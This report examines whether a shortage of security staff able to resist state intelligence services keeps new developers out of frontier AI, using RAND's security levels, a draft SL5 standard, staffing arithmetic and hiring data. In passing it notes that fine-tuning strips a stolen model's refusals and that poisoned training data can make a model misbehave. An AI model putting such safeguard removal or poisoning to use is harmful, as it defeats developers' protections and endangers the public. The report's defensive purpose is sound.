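# The shortage of security staff able to defend against intelligence services, as a barrier to new frontier AI developers

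## Intelligence services as attackers, security levels and barriers to entry

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. Their models are worth stealing, and the likely thieves include the intelligence services of powerful states, which have far more people, money and patience than the criminals most companies worry about. A company that wants to become a frontier developer (an entrant) may therefore need staff who know how to keep such a service out. Few people have done that work, and governments, established developers and the large technology companies behind those developers also want to hire them. This report calls the developers and technology companies in that group the incumbents.

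### Model weights and why a state would steal them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

Model weights are attractive to thieves because they are expensive to produce but cost little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of 2023. Running a model from its weights cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief still needs computers and some knowledge of the model's architecture (its internal layout), but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

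Theft also removes the developer's safeguards. Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, explained in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a developer's monitoring of its customers no longer matters once the thief runs the model privately, and that a little further training removes the model's refusals. Nevo granted that a stolen model loses value in economic competition between countries once its maker has a better one, which may take only months, though he thought a theft might still save the thief years. This matters much less for misuse, because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its successor comes out.

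States have a further motive to target models that can automate AI research. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) argue in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that such models could speed up their own improvement, which gives a state strong reason to acquire one or to stop a rival from having it. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Chinese firms have drawn billions of tokens out of US models since at least late 2024, likely with their government's awareness, and have saved time and money by doing so. Distillation trains one model on another's answers without copying its weights, so the advisory is evidence of motive but not of weight theft. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reports that former officials told Congress in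 July 2026 that US agencies have not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology.

### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation, and defined a matching security level (SL) for each. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on protecting research know-how, keeps the same classes.

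| Level | Attacker it should stop | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing in place |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but legitimate access |
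| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state service | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of published knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The attacker at SL5 has ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget of the attacker at SL4. RAND estimates that the leading states can mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of SL5-type operations, for the targets they care about most. An entrant that has not yet trained a leading model would probably face an SL4-type operation. A billion-dollar SL5-type operation becomes plausible once the entrant's models rival those of the incumbents.

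Each level includes the requirements of those below it, and the cost rises quickly. RAND's benchmark for SL3 includes two independent layers of security, so an attacker who defeats one still faces another. SL4 has four layers and SL5 has eight. RAND says an SL4 system can "likely" stop most of the operations it faces, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve for the time being, and expected that any developer attempting it would need help from the national security community.

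The 30 or so experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 operation. If the first group is right, a new developer needs a competent security team with a few unusual members. If the second is right, no amount of hiring would protect the developer from the worst case, and the shortage of staff matters mainly at SL4.

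### How defence against an intelligence service differs

Most corporate security consists of thoroughly applying well-understood measures, such as updating software, enforcing strong passwords and filtering email. That is roughly SL2, and it works because most attackers have no particular victim in mind and will move on to an easier one. An intelligence service that wants a particular company's model will keep trying and can switch methods. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, and judged eight of them feasible only for the attackers in the SL4 and SL5 rows. Strength against one method does not make up for weakness against another, so a developer with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

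Patience is the easiest difference to document. In the SolarWinds operation, which investigators attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the attackers hid a back door in routine updates of a widely used software product. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers then targeted about 200 of them, including Microsoft, the security firm FireEye and several US government departments. The code stayed dormant for about two weeks before contacting the attackers, who ran each intrusion by hand. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers had around 14 months of undetected access.

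Intelligence services also recruit people. RAND's list includes bribery, extortion, and placing a candidate in a job at the target. In Nevo's example, a developer gives 50 employees full access to the weights and is 98% sure of each one's loyalty. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 stay loyal is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so a leak is more likely than not. With ten such employees, the chance of a leak is still about 18%. The 98% is hypothetical, but the example shows why a defence at this level needs counterintelligence (work to detect and stop foreign spying, including the recruitment of staff), and why reducing the number of people with access does more than vetting them harder. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked human sources as their highest-priority threat. An employee can pass on research know-how in a single conversation,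 with no file for software to detect. The insider threat, meaning theft or sabotage by someone with legitimate access, is a concern for incumbents too. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports researchers' calls for tighter limits on employees' access after an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI.

Attackers can also use hardware and physical access. Anyone can buy a $180 USB cable that looks ordinary but gives a remote attacker control of a computer. A state can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the developer, or send someone into a hotel room where an employee has left a laptop. RAND's supply-chain checks for SL3 cover even air conditioners.

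Techniques that nobody outside the intelligence services knows about are the hardest to plan for. *The AI Security Landscape*, by Lahav and Nevo, gives the example of TEMPEST, the reading of a machine's contents from the electromagnetic radiation it gives off. The researcher Wim van Eck published the method in 1985, but several states had been using it since the Second World War, so for four decades most potential victims did not know they needed to defend against it. States have similar advantages in zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about. China requires any organisation with a presence in the country to report the flaws it finds to the government, which passes them to its own hackers.

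A state has already paid for its hacking tools and staff, so one more operation costs it little. This undermines the usual commercial practice of estimating what a break-in would cost an attacker and asking whether the prize is worth it. Intelligence sources gave Lahav and Nevo an estimate that China alone employs over 100,000 state hackers, and RAND interprets a 2023 statement by the FBI director as implying more than 175,000.

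### Skill, experience and clearance

Security staff learn to defend against intelligence services mainly by facing their attacks, and few organisations offer that experience. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Textbooks and conference talks therefore over-represent operations that failed or came to light. RAND found that even some senior security experts did not know of certain state tools, or assumed they could not work. Intelligence agencies and a few companies that states have attacked repeatedly, such as Google and Microsoft, hold a fuller record. From here on, "experienced defender" means someone who has protected an organisation of either kind against a state intelligence service. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies now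 recruit experienced defenders from government.

Discussions of the shortage often conflate skill, experience of state attackers and security clearance. Skill is the ability to do a technical or investigative job well, such as designing an encrypted storage system or searching access records for signs of theft. Experience of state attackers means having worked against them. A security clearance is a government's decision, after an investigation, that a person may see classified information. An excellent cloud engineer may have only skill. A Google engineer who helped to expel Chinese hackers may have skill and experience but no clearance. A retired case officer may know how an intelligence service recruits an employee but be unable to configure a server. Many people hold clearances because they keep accounts or maintain buildings for a defence contractor.

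Employers do list these qualifications separately. According to *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, OpenAI's advertisement for a senior security investigator asks for command of several monitoring tools, at least eight years of investigative work and a US clearance. The experience requirement is ambiguous, since a person could investigate fraud for eight years without facing a foreign intelligence service. An employer that insists on finding every qualification in one person will have very few candidates. A team can spread the requirements across its members, and it may not need clearances for work that involves no classified information. Thiergart and colleagues replace clearances with private vetting, the checks a company runs on its own staff without government powers, but leave open whether that is good enough against an SL5 attacker.

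### What counts as a barrier to entry

Economists have two rival definitions of a barrier to entry, and whether the shortage counts as one can depend on which is used. *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) describes both. In 1956, Joe Bain defined a barrier as "an advantage of established sellers in an industry over potential entrant sellers", measured by how far established sellers can keep prices above the competitive level without attracting new firms. George Stigler's 1968 definition is narrower. He counted only costs that new firms must bear and existing firms do not, which excludes any cost that existing firms also bore when they entered.

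*Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) uses a small model to show how a cost that is the same for every firm can still keep newcomers out. Demand is Q = 1 − P, where P is the price and Q the quantity sold, and the only cost of production is a one-off outlay F that a firm cannot recover if it leaves. A firm alone in the market charges 1/2 and earns 1/4 before that outlay. If N newcomers join it and each firm chooses its output in light of the others', every firm earns 1/(N+2)² before the outlay, so a single newcomer can expect 1/9, or about 0.11. If F is 0.12, the incumbent makes 0.13 after its outlay, but a newcomer would spend 0.12 to earn 0.11, so it stays out. Bain would call F a barrier because the incumbent can keep charging the monopoly price without attracting entry, while Stigler would not because both firms face the same F.

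Security wages can act as a fixed cost of entry. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that companies pay former intelligence officers $500,000 a year, so a team of twenty would cost $10 million a year. The size of the team depends mostly on the attacker and hardly on the number of customers. A developer with sales of $10 billion would therefore spend 0.1% of its revenue on the team, while one with sales of $50 million would spend 20%. An entrant must also pay these wages for months or years before it has a product to sell, and it cannot recover the money if the venture fails. The high wage is therefore a possible barrier in Bain's sense, but not in Stigler's as long as incumbents also pay the going rate, and they are still hiring in this market.

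The shortage is a barrier in Stigler's sense only if entrants bear a cost that incumbents do not. An entrant might have to offer the same person more pay than an incumbent would, because its shares are riskier. Customers, investors or a government might also demand that an entrant be able to resist state attackers from its first day, whereas the incumbents grew large without that level of security and added it later.

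Neither definition accounts well for time, which may be what an entrant lacks most. McAfee and Mialon describe a separate "antitrust" barrier, a cost that delays entry and leaves the public worse off than immediate entry at the same cost would have. They also distinguish costs that block entry on their own from "ancillary" ones that only reinforce other obstacles. A security payroll looks ancillary next to the cost of training a frontier model. Schmalensee criticises a 1945 judgment against the aluminium producer Alcoa, in which the court counted the company's "elite of personnel" among the advantages that shut out rivals. He thought the test should instead be what a newcomer needs in order to compete, however good the incumbent's staff are. OpenAI may well employ the best former intelligence officers, but an entrant could still manage with the next best.

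The claim to test is that entrants cannot staff a defence that can resist state attackers in time, and therefore stay out of the market, arrive late, or enter with weaker protection. Only staying out and arriving late count as barriers to entry in any of these senses. A developer with weaker protection has still entered the market, and much of the harm would fall on others if its weights were stolen.

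## Deciding which security specialists a new developer needs, and how many

To find out how scarce its security staff will be, a new developer first has to turn a security level into a list of jobs. The most detailed guide is the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as version 0.1 in March 2026. They expect to revise it, and this version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and trained staff. Older government standards cover the routine work, so a job list drawn from the draft alone would be too short. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft, says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it wants US laboratories to be able to switch on SL5 protection within three to six months of deciding to. That is little time to recruit and vet a team, so a developer with this aim has to hire much of it beforehand.

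### Jobs in each stream of the SL5 Standard

The standard divides security work into five streams: network, physical, machine, personnel and supply chain. It specifies measures but not the jobs needed to carry them out, so each developer has to work those out itself.

Under the network stream, the developer does its most sensitive work on a network with no outside connections. This network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller isolated networks that hold the weights and run only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, so copying a whole model would take impractically long even if every other defence failed. The developer needs network engineers, monitoring analysts and encryption key specialists, who also look after the encryption devices on each link between sites. People mostly learn to run isolated networks in intelligence agencies,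 armed forces and defence contractors, because most commercial networks exist to connect staff to the internet. The developer also needs software security engineers to test and sign code, which many of them learn to do at large technology companies. Software has no stream of its own in the standard, although the SL5 Task Force has a working group for it.

The physical stream centres on Red Zones, the areas where staff may store or process protected information. These zones follow the US government's specification for rooms that hold secret intelligence. They have no gaps in the enclosure, normally no windows, interlocking doors, and shielding against stray radio signals. The developer needs someone who has built such rooms, an engineer who can measure the signals that escape from them, a site security manager and guards. The guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive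 material is lying open, or 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. Most people with this experience have worked at military or intelligence sites, or for the contractors that build them.

The machine stream concerns AI chips, which should keep the weights secret even from an attacker who controls the rest of the computer. Hardware security engineers write the necessary features into purchase contracts and test a sample of the delivered chips. They typically come from chip designers, or from makers of phones, payment cards and games consoles, all devices that people try to break open. A chip maker must add these features before it finalises a design, so the engineers have to start negotiating years before delivery. An entrant that buys few chips will probably have less influence over the design than a large incumbent, however good its engineers are.

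For the personnel stream, the developer needs vetting officers who interview candidates and their referees, and investigators who look for signs that an employee is stealing or under outside pressure. Former counterintelligence officers know this work best, though police and bank-fraud investigators have some of the skills. The standard also calls for an insider-threat team drawn from information security, personnel security, legal, human resources and physical security. The team's lawyer will have to work out how much monitoring is feasible under the laws of California and Illinois, which Thiergart and colleagues are unsure about. A few highly trusted employees serve as custodians of the weights. When an operation on the weights requires two people's approval, one of them must be a custodian.

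The supply-chain stream needs investigators to check suppliers and the suppliers' own suppliers, and inspectors to X-ray components and test them for tampering. Defence and aerospace companies train many such people. Training data also counts as a supply, because an attacker can plant material in it that makes a model misbehave. The developer must store outside data separately until software has screened it, and people must review what the software quarantines. Thiergart and colleagues call reliable detection of such material an open research problem, so a developer cannot hire someone who already knows how to do it and has to find AI researchers willing to work on the problem.

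### Jobs that appear only at the highest levels

RAND's measures for each level show when a developer starts to need each type of work. An SL5 team also does everything in the SL3 and SL4 columns.

| Work | SL3 | Added at SL4 | Added at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 24 people or 5% of all staff, whichever is larger | About 100 people or more | No separate figure |
| Experience of state attackers | At least one person | At least ten people, with experience of both attack and defence | No separate figure |
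| Guarding | Guards or locks at data centres; hourly sweeps for intruders | Guards and digital systems on every access route at all times | Several armed guards at all times; nobody works alone |
| Finding unknown flaws | An elite outside team that attacks the developer's systems | Staff who can find new flaws in software used worldwide | A dedicated team that hunts for flaws affecting the weights |
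| Hardware | Reputable suppliers; monthly sweeps for planted devices | Audits of the code inside devices; security limits built into hardware | Weekly device inspections; mathematical proof that key components work correctly |
| Staff | Background checks; repeat screening every six months for people with sensitive access | Closer monitoring, with help from counterintelligence agencies if possible | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for senior and key staff |

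RAND calls for armed guards, bodyguards, weekly device inspectors and engineers who can prove a chip design correct only at SL5. The need for the scarcest knowledge, first-hand experience of state attacks, rises from one person at SL3 to ten at SL4. RAND counts experience of carrying out such attacks as well as stopping them, so some of the ten could be former government hackers who have never defended a company.

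RAND presents its headcounts as rough minimums based on consultation with experts. These minimums take up a much larger share of a small company's workforce. Under the SL3 rule, every company with up to 480 employees needs 24 security staff, which is 12% of the workforce at a company of 200. At SL4, a company of that size would need about 100, or half its workforce. A developer with 3,000 employees needs 150 security staff for SL3, which is already more than the minimum for SL4. It would have to change who is on the team to reach SL4, but it might not need to add staff.

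### Protecting know-how as well as weights

A rival that learns how a developer trains its models may not need to steal the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), matched to the same five attackers, for protecting the techniques that make models better or cheaper to train. These measures are additional to weight security, but a developer can choose a lower level for its insights, as in their example of a company that aims for SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights. The lower level probably requires fewer staff, since ISL2 consists mainly of standard security practices applied across the company, such as encrypted devices, limits on who can open which files, staff training and exit procedures. Managers also share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, but they don't set up formal compartments.

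From ISL3, the developer divides its research into compartments. Each needs someone to own it, keep the list of people allowed in and monitor what passes between it and the others. At ISL4, a team tracks building entries, travel and unusual meetings by staff who handle critical insights. Other staff approve foreign trips, review papers before publication, search people leaving secure areas and listen for hidden radio transmitters. Holders of powerful access rights must rotate and take holidays so that a substitute has a chance to notice misconduct, so each of their posts needs a second trained person. Outside assessors test every compartment separately, so the cost of testing grows with the number of compartments. At ISL5, nobody may work in two of the most sensitive compartments, and each of these has its own purchasing channels.

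Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the labour involved with the example of a researcher who wants to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data. With no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At ISL3, the compartment's owner authorises a summary that leaves out the recipe, and a researcher with access writes it. At ISL5, the request goes through an administrator, two researchers prepare the answer together, and a security officer reviews it before it is transferred on removable media under a two-person rule. Answering the question at ISL5 therefore takes at least four people instead of one, including two researchers who would otherwise be improving models.

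### Permanent, part-time and shared jobs

Specialists whose work comes in bursts can be part-time or serve several companies. An engineer who measures radio emissions is busy while a Red Zone is under construction and afterwards returns only for periodic tests. Supplier investigators also have quiet periods. The lawyer and human-resources specialist on the insider-threat team can keep their ordinary jobs. RAND calls for an outside team to test the developer's defences by attacking them.

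Custodians, monitoring analysts, the lead insider-threat investigator and the engineers responsible for the overall design should be permanent staff. They need to know what normal activity looks like at the company, and sharing them would give outsiders knowledge of its defences. Access rules also limit sharing. RAND's SL4 measures bar third parties from the protected area, so the developer could not share even a repair technician with another company. The SL5 Standard admits vendors if a fully vetted employee escorts them continuously.

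### Why one strong speciality is not enough

Hiring more of the specialists who are easiest to find can fail to make a developer more secure. *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), by the economist Hal Varian, offers a simple model of why. It compares systems whose reliability depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the greatest single effort, or on the smallest. In the last case, called the weakest-link case, reliability is P(min(x₁, …, xₙ)), where each x is one party's effort and P is the chance that the system holds, which rises with effort.

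Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer stops 99% of attacks through its network, 90% through its hardware and 60% through its employees. An attacker who knows these figures will approach the employees and succeed 40% of the time. Hiring more network engineers might raise the 99% to 99.9%, but the attacker's chance of success would stay the same. A counterintelligence officer who raised the 60% to 75% would cut that chance from 40% to 25%.

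Varian mainly studied separate parties who each choose their own effort. In the weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of security for everyone. Inside a developer, this could be a research team that finds security a nuisance and keeps an extra copy of the weights on a convenient server. RAND cites such copies as one way thieves can get around an otherwise comprehensive defence.

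The model overstates the attacker's advantage, because real attackers do not know in advance which route is weakest and must spend time and money finding out. Multiple layers of security also help on any single route. RAND's eight independent layers at SL5 resemble Varian's greatest-effort case, because one surviving layer is enough to stop the thief. But the layers have to cover every route, and that requires a wide range of specialists. For their work on insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 workshop participants from nine fields, including only one specialist in radio attacks and one in supply-chain attacks.

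### A minimum team

Round-the-clock posts account for much of the headcount. Each takes about five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and an employee on a 40-hour week is paid for 2,080, which holidays, illness and training might reduce to 1,750 hours of cover. The SL5 Standard's two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present in a Red Zone "at all times". Meeting that rule takes about ten people if the area is always occupied.

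The table below shows a team for a hypothetical developer with 1,000 employees and one protected site. The two-person rule and the make-up of the insider-threat team come from the SL5 Standard, while the armed guards and flaw-hunting team come from RAND. The other staffing numbers are deliberately low assumptions.

| Job | Assumption | People |
|---|---|---|
| Custodians in the protected area | Two present at all times | 10 |
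| Armed guards | Two on duty at all times | 10 |
| Monitoring analysts | One on duty at all times | 5 |
| Network and software engineers | One on call, each for one week in six | 6 |
| Hardware and encryption engineers | One on call, each for one week in six | 6 |
| Insider-threat team | Three full-time, plus a lawyer and a human-resources specialist at half-time | 4 |
| Supplier and device inspectors | One pair | 2 |
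| Flaw-hunting team | Small permanent group | 4 |
| Head of security | One | 1 |
| **Total** | Full-time equivalents | **48** |

More than half of the team, 25 people, is needed to keep five posts staffed around the clock. The total is about half of RAND's minimum for SL4, which suggests that it is too low. It leaves out bodyguards, reviewers of quarantined data, ordinary office security and escorts. Many escorts could be needed, because every workstation on the protected network has to be in a Red Zone, which only people in the standard's highest vetting tier may enter unescorted. Taken literally, this means that each researcher must either pass that vetting or work under escort.

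Most of these 48 people are not experienced defenders. Guards are not scarce, and a developer can train a careful technician to be the second person in a room. If RAND's figure is about right, ten people, or about a fifth of the team, have experience of state attackers. The shortage mainly affects those ten and a few rare specialists, such as the hardware engineers.

A company with a tenth of the workforce needs only slightly fewer security staff. Suppose it has 100 employees, halves its insider-threat and flaw-hunting teams to two people each, and puts its engineers on call one week in four, which reduces each on-call group from six to four. Its security team shrinks by only 17%, from 48 to 40, and makes up 40% of the company instead of just under 5%.

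Closing the protected area at night would save more. The standard does not make entirely clear whether an empty room satisfies the two-person rule, but such rules are usually meant to prevent anyone from being inside alone. Keeping two people inside for 50 hours a week takes 5,200 staff hours a year, or three employees instead of ten. Guards would still be needed at night to respond to alarms. If a machine failed during a training run at night, nobody could repair it until morning or until two custodians came in. A second site that is always occupied would add at least 20 people, ten inside and ten on guard.

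Ten custodians also leave no margin for departures. If one resigns, the other nine can cover only 15,750 of the 17,520 hours the rule requires each year, so each must work extra hours, at a rate of almost 200 a year, until a replacement has been vetted. An entrant that hires only the minimum will break its own rule or overwork its staff the first time someone leaves.

### Planning mistakes

A developer that counts compliance staff as defenders can reach the right headcount and still have a weak defence. The two are easy to confuse because both work in the security department and refer to the same standards. Compliance staff collect evidence that a measure exists, but they do not usually watch for intruders, question a suspicious employee or take a server apart. The draft SL5 Standard increases the risk of confusion by letting a company's own chief security officer or site manager certify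 its Red Zones, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance. A sensible staffing plan would leave compliance posts out of the 48.

Another mistake is to hire a well-known security chief and postpone hiring the rest of the team. Even SL2 requires qualified staff on call day and night, and one person cannot cover every shift. The chief also needs authority. At SL4, RAND wants the security team to have what it calls "unreasonable" power to refuse compromises with managers, developers and customers. Even a chief with the power to delay a product launch needs staff to find out whether someone has already copied the weights.

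Planning only for attackers at the network's edge is harder to avoid, because it can come from the planners' own backgrounds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted whether advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. An entrant whose early hires all come from cloud companies may therefore never advertise for the other specialists. It would still need them if it disconnected its network. Under the SL5 Standard, large transfers between weight enclaves must travel on encrypted storage devices, so the developer must be able to trust the people who carry the devices.

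## Recruiting experienced defenders in competition with laboratories, technology companies and governments

RAND's minimum for SL4 includes ten people with experience of state attackers. A new developer trying to hire such people will find no reliable count of them. The familiar statistics on security hiring cover everyone in cybersecurity, most of whom have never faced an intelligence service.

### What the workforce surveys measure

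For years ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals, published an estimate of the "workforce gap", which was the number of professionals organisations said they needed to be properly secure minus the number already employed. Security Management's *Mind the Gaps* reports that the 2024 gap was 4.8 million people, compared with 5.5 million employed. This figure includes many posts that no employer has agreed to pay for. ISC2 dropped the estimate from its 2025 report, *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities*, because the 16,029 survey respondents now ranked a lack of skills above a lack of people. In that survey, 33% said their organisation lacked the budget for an adequate team, and 24% reported security layoffs in the previous year.

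CyberSeek, a joint project of the trade association CompTIA, the data firm Lightcast and a US government programme, bases its figures on job adverts instead. The table combines figures from its 2023 release, as reported by WRAL TechWire, with those from CompTIA's *Cybersecurity career opportunities outpace supply, new CyberSeek data reveals* (2024) and *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025).

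| Release | US job adverts over 12 months | Workers available per 100 needed | Estimated shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 663,434 | 69 | 466,225 |
| 2024 | Nearly 470,000 | 85 | 225,200 |
| 2025 | 514,359 | 74 | No figure given |

The estimated shortfall halved between 2023 and 2024, mostly because employers posted almost 200,000 fewer job adverts. The workforce grew only from about 1.1 million to 1.2 million.

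Critics argue that employers create much of the gap through the requirements in those adverts. Schneier (2023), in *On the Cybersecurity Jobs Shortage*, wrote that a widely repeated figure of 3.5 million unfilled jobs had never made sense to him. He quoted Ben Rothke, who saw no shortage of generalists, middle managers or people claiming to be competent security chiefs. Lee (2026), in *Cracking Cyber’s Talent Gap Challenge*, also denies that the problem is too few candidates. IANS's *The Cybersecurity Skills Gap Isn’t What You Think* (2026), based on 515 security professionals, found that job descriptions and certification requirements lag behind changes in the work. An employer that demands several certificates for routine monitoring can reject capable applicants and then report a shortage.

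Recent data on job adverts partly support the critics. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US adverts in the first nine months of 2026, 26.4% fewer than a year earlier and the lowest total for those months in four years. But 2025 was unusually strong, and the 2026 total is only about 4% below that of 2024. SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) reports that adverts grew by 9.5% across the G7 countries in the six months to March.

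Neither side of this argument counts experienced defenders. CyberSN sorts adverts into 45 roles by type of work, and CyberSeek sorts them into broad categories, the smallest of which is "Investigation", with 19,525 adverts. Neither records whom the employee will defend against. An incident responder who has spent a career on ransomware in hospitals would appear in the same category as one who has spent years removing Chinese military hackers from a defence contractor.

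The surveys are more useful for the rest of an entrant's team. Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, reports that adverts for penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, fell by nearly half in a year. ISC2 found that security layoffs were most commonly reported at companies with more than 10,000 staff (32%) and in cloud services (33%). A new developer looking for network engineers and people to find flaws in late 2026 is therefore recruiting in a fairly weak job market. AI security engineers are an exception, since adverts for them more than tripled, though only to about 2,400.

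### A rough estimate of the pool

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, is probably the largest source of experienced defenders. According to The Star's *US spy agency risks talent exodus amid morale slump, Trump fears* (2017), it had roughly 36,000 employees and was losing a little under 6% of them each year, or about 2,000 people. Many of those leaving would have been linguists, mathematicians, administrators or specialists in breaking into foreign networks. If 5% to 20% had the experience for one of RAND's ten posts, 100 to 400 qualified people were leaving each year. If half of them wanted a job at a technology company, 50 to 200 a year would have been available.

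Other sources include the CIA, the FBI's counterintelligence staff, military cyber units, allied agencies and the few companies that states attack constantly. If together they supply as many people as the NSA, the annual flow is 100 to 400. Ten years of leavers would make a pool of 1,000 to 4,000, before subtracting those who have retired or changed profession. Both proportions are guesses, and the NSA figures are nine years old, so the result is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Even the upper end is about a third of 1% of the US cybersecurity workforce, so CyberSeek's totals would barely change if the pool doubled or disappeared.

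An entrant looking for ten people needs between 2.5% and 10% of a year's flow, which seems manageable for one company. If five entrants looked at once, they would need 50 people. Even before counting the incumbents' hires, that is half the flow at the low end of the estimate and an eighth at the high end.

Experienced defenders also specialise, so an entrant that needs both an insider-threat investigator and a hardware inspector may have a few dozen candidates for each post, most of them already employed.

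### Counterintelligence hires at Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia

Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, has counted the people AI companies hire for counterintelligence work. Reuters published the figures in November 2026, and Ma reports them.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | No figure reported | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | No figure reported | No figure reported | 16 |

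The three companies hired 71 people in less than 11 months of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI each hired more than twice as many as in all of 2025. If all 71 were experienced defenders, they could make up between a sixth and more than two-thirds of the annual flow estimated above.

Workforce-data companies collect public professional profiles and job adverts, and use software to sort job titles into occupations. This method can miss a former intelligence officer who has no public profile or describes the job vaguely. It can also wrongly count a fraud analyst as security staff because the job title contains "threat" or "investigations". Recent hires tend to appear late because people often take time to update their profiles.

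Some of these hires are not engineers. Huxiu describes two very different posts at Anthropic. A threat-intelligence engineer tracks hacking groups, analyses their malware and writes detection rules. Applicants need at least five years' experience, demonstrable knowledge of a particular state or criminal hacking group, and the ability to write production software. An internal-risk investigator follows up alerts about employees and conducts sensitive interviews with them.

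### Pay, vacancies and familiar names

Pay indicates scarcity better than the general surveys do. Most of the counterintelligence salaries in Revelio's data are between $200,000 and $500,000. Anthropic offers its threat-intelligence engineer $320,000 to $405,000. In early 2024, OpenAI advertised for an insider-risk investigator with three years' experience at $140,000 to $275,000. Its 2026 advert for a senior investigator asks for eight years' experience and offers $230,400 to $500,000, plus shares and a bonus. The bottom of the range is 65% higher and the top 82% higher, but some of that increase reflects seniority, so it overstates how much more the same person would earn. Huxiu puts the total pay of the best-paid corporate security chiefs, including shares, at $1 million to $4 million.

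Time to fill a post would be the most direct measure of delay, but the public data are poor. CompTIA reports that recruiting for cybersecurity jobs takes 21% longer than average, which would add about two weeks to a ten-week vacancy. That figure includes junior analysts, and experienced defenders surely take longer to find. Many will also have notice periods or unvested shares at their current employer.

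Revelio's counts suggest, more crudely, that recruiting ten people would take 13 months at OpenAI's 2025 pace of nine hires a year, or six to seven months at Nvidia's 2026 pace. A newcomer with no reputation will probably be closer to the slower pace, though both companies may have been able to hire faster. If the developer needs the whole team before it trains a model worth stealing, it should allow about a year for recruitment, much of which can overlap with raising money and building data centres.

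Public appointments show AI developers drawing on the same agencies. This is weaker evidence of a tiny pool of defenders than the same individuals moving between the main employers would be. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, on its board in 2024. Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former CIA deputy director, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, to an advisory council in 2025. According to Constantin, OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security the same year.

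Of these four, only Mahairas holds a post that involves running a company's defences. Intelligence Online's *Ruée du secteur de l'IA vers les anciens du renseignement* (2026) attributes part of the rush for former agency chiefs to AI companies wanting to win public contracts and reassure the administration. A former NSA director on the board may still help with recruitment through their contacts. An entrant should count such a person as a recruiter or adviser, not as filling one of the ten posts.

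Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security consultancy, told Reuters that demand for people with relevant experience exceeds supply and that AI firms had "snapped up a lot of security talent". His firm benefits when companies worry about security, but the salaries and the hiring record support his account.

### Demand from the large technology companies

The *Financial Times* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff. Constantin's account of that article adds that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter. Enforcing that restriction takes staff, so Meta is presumably trying to hire some of the same people.

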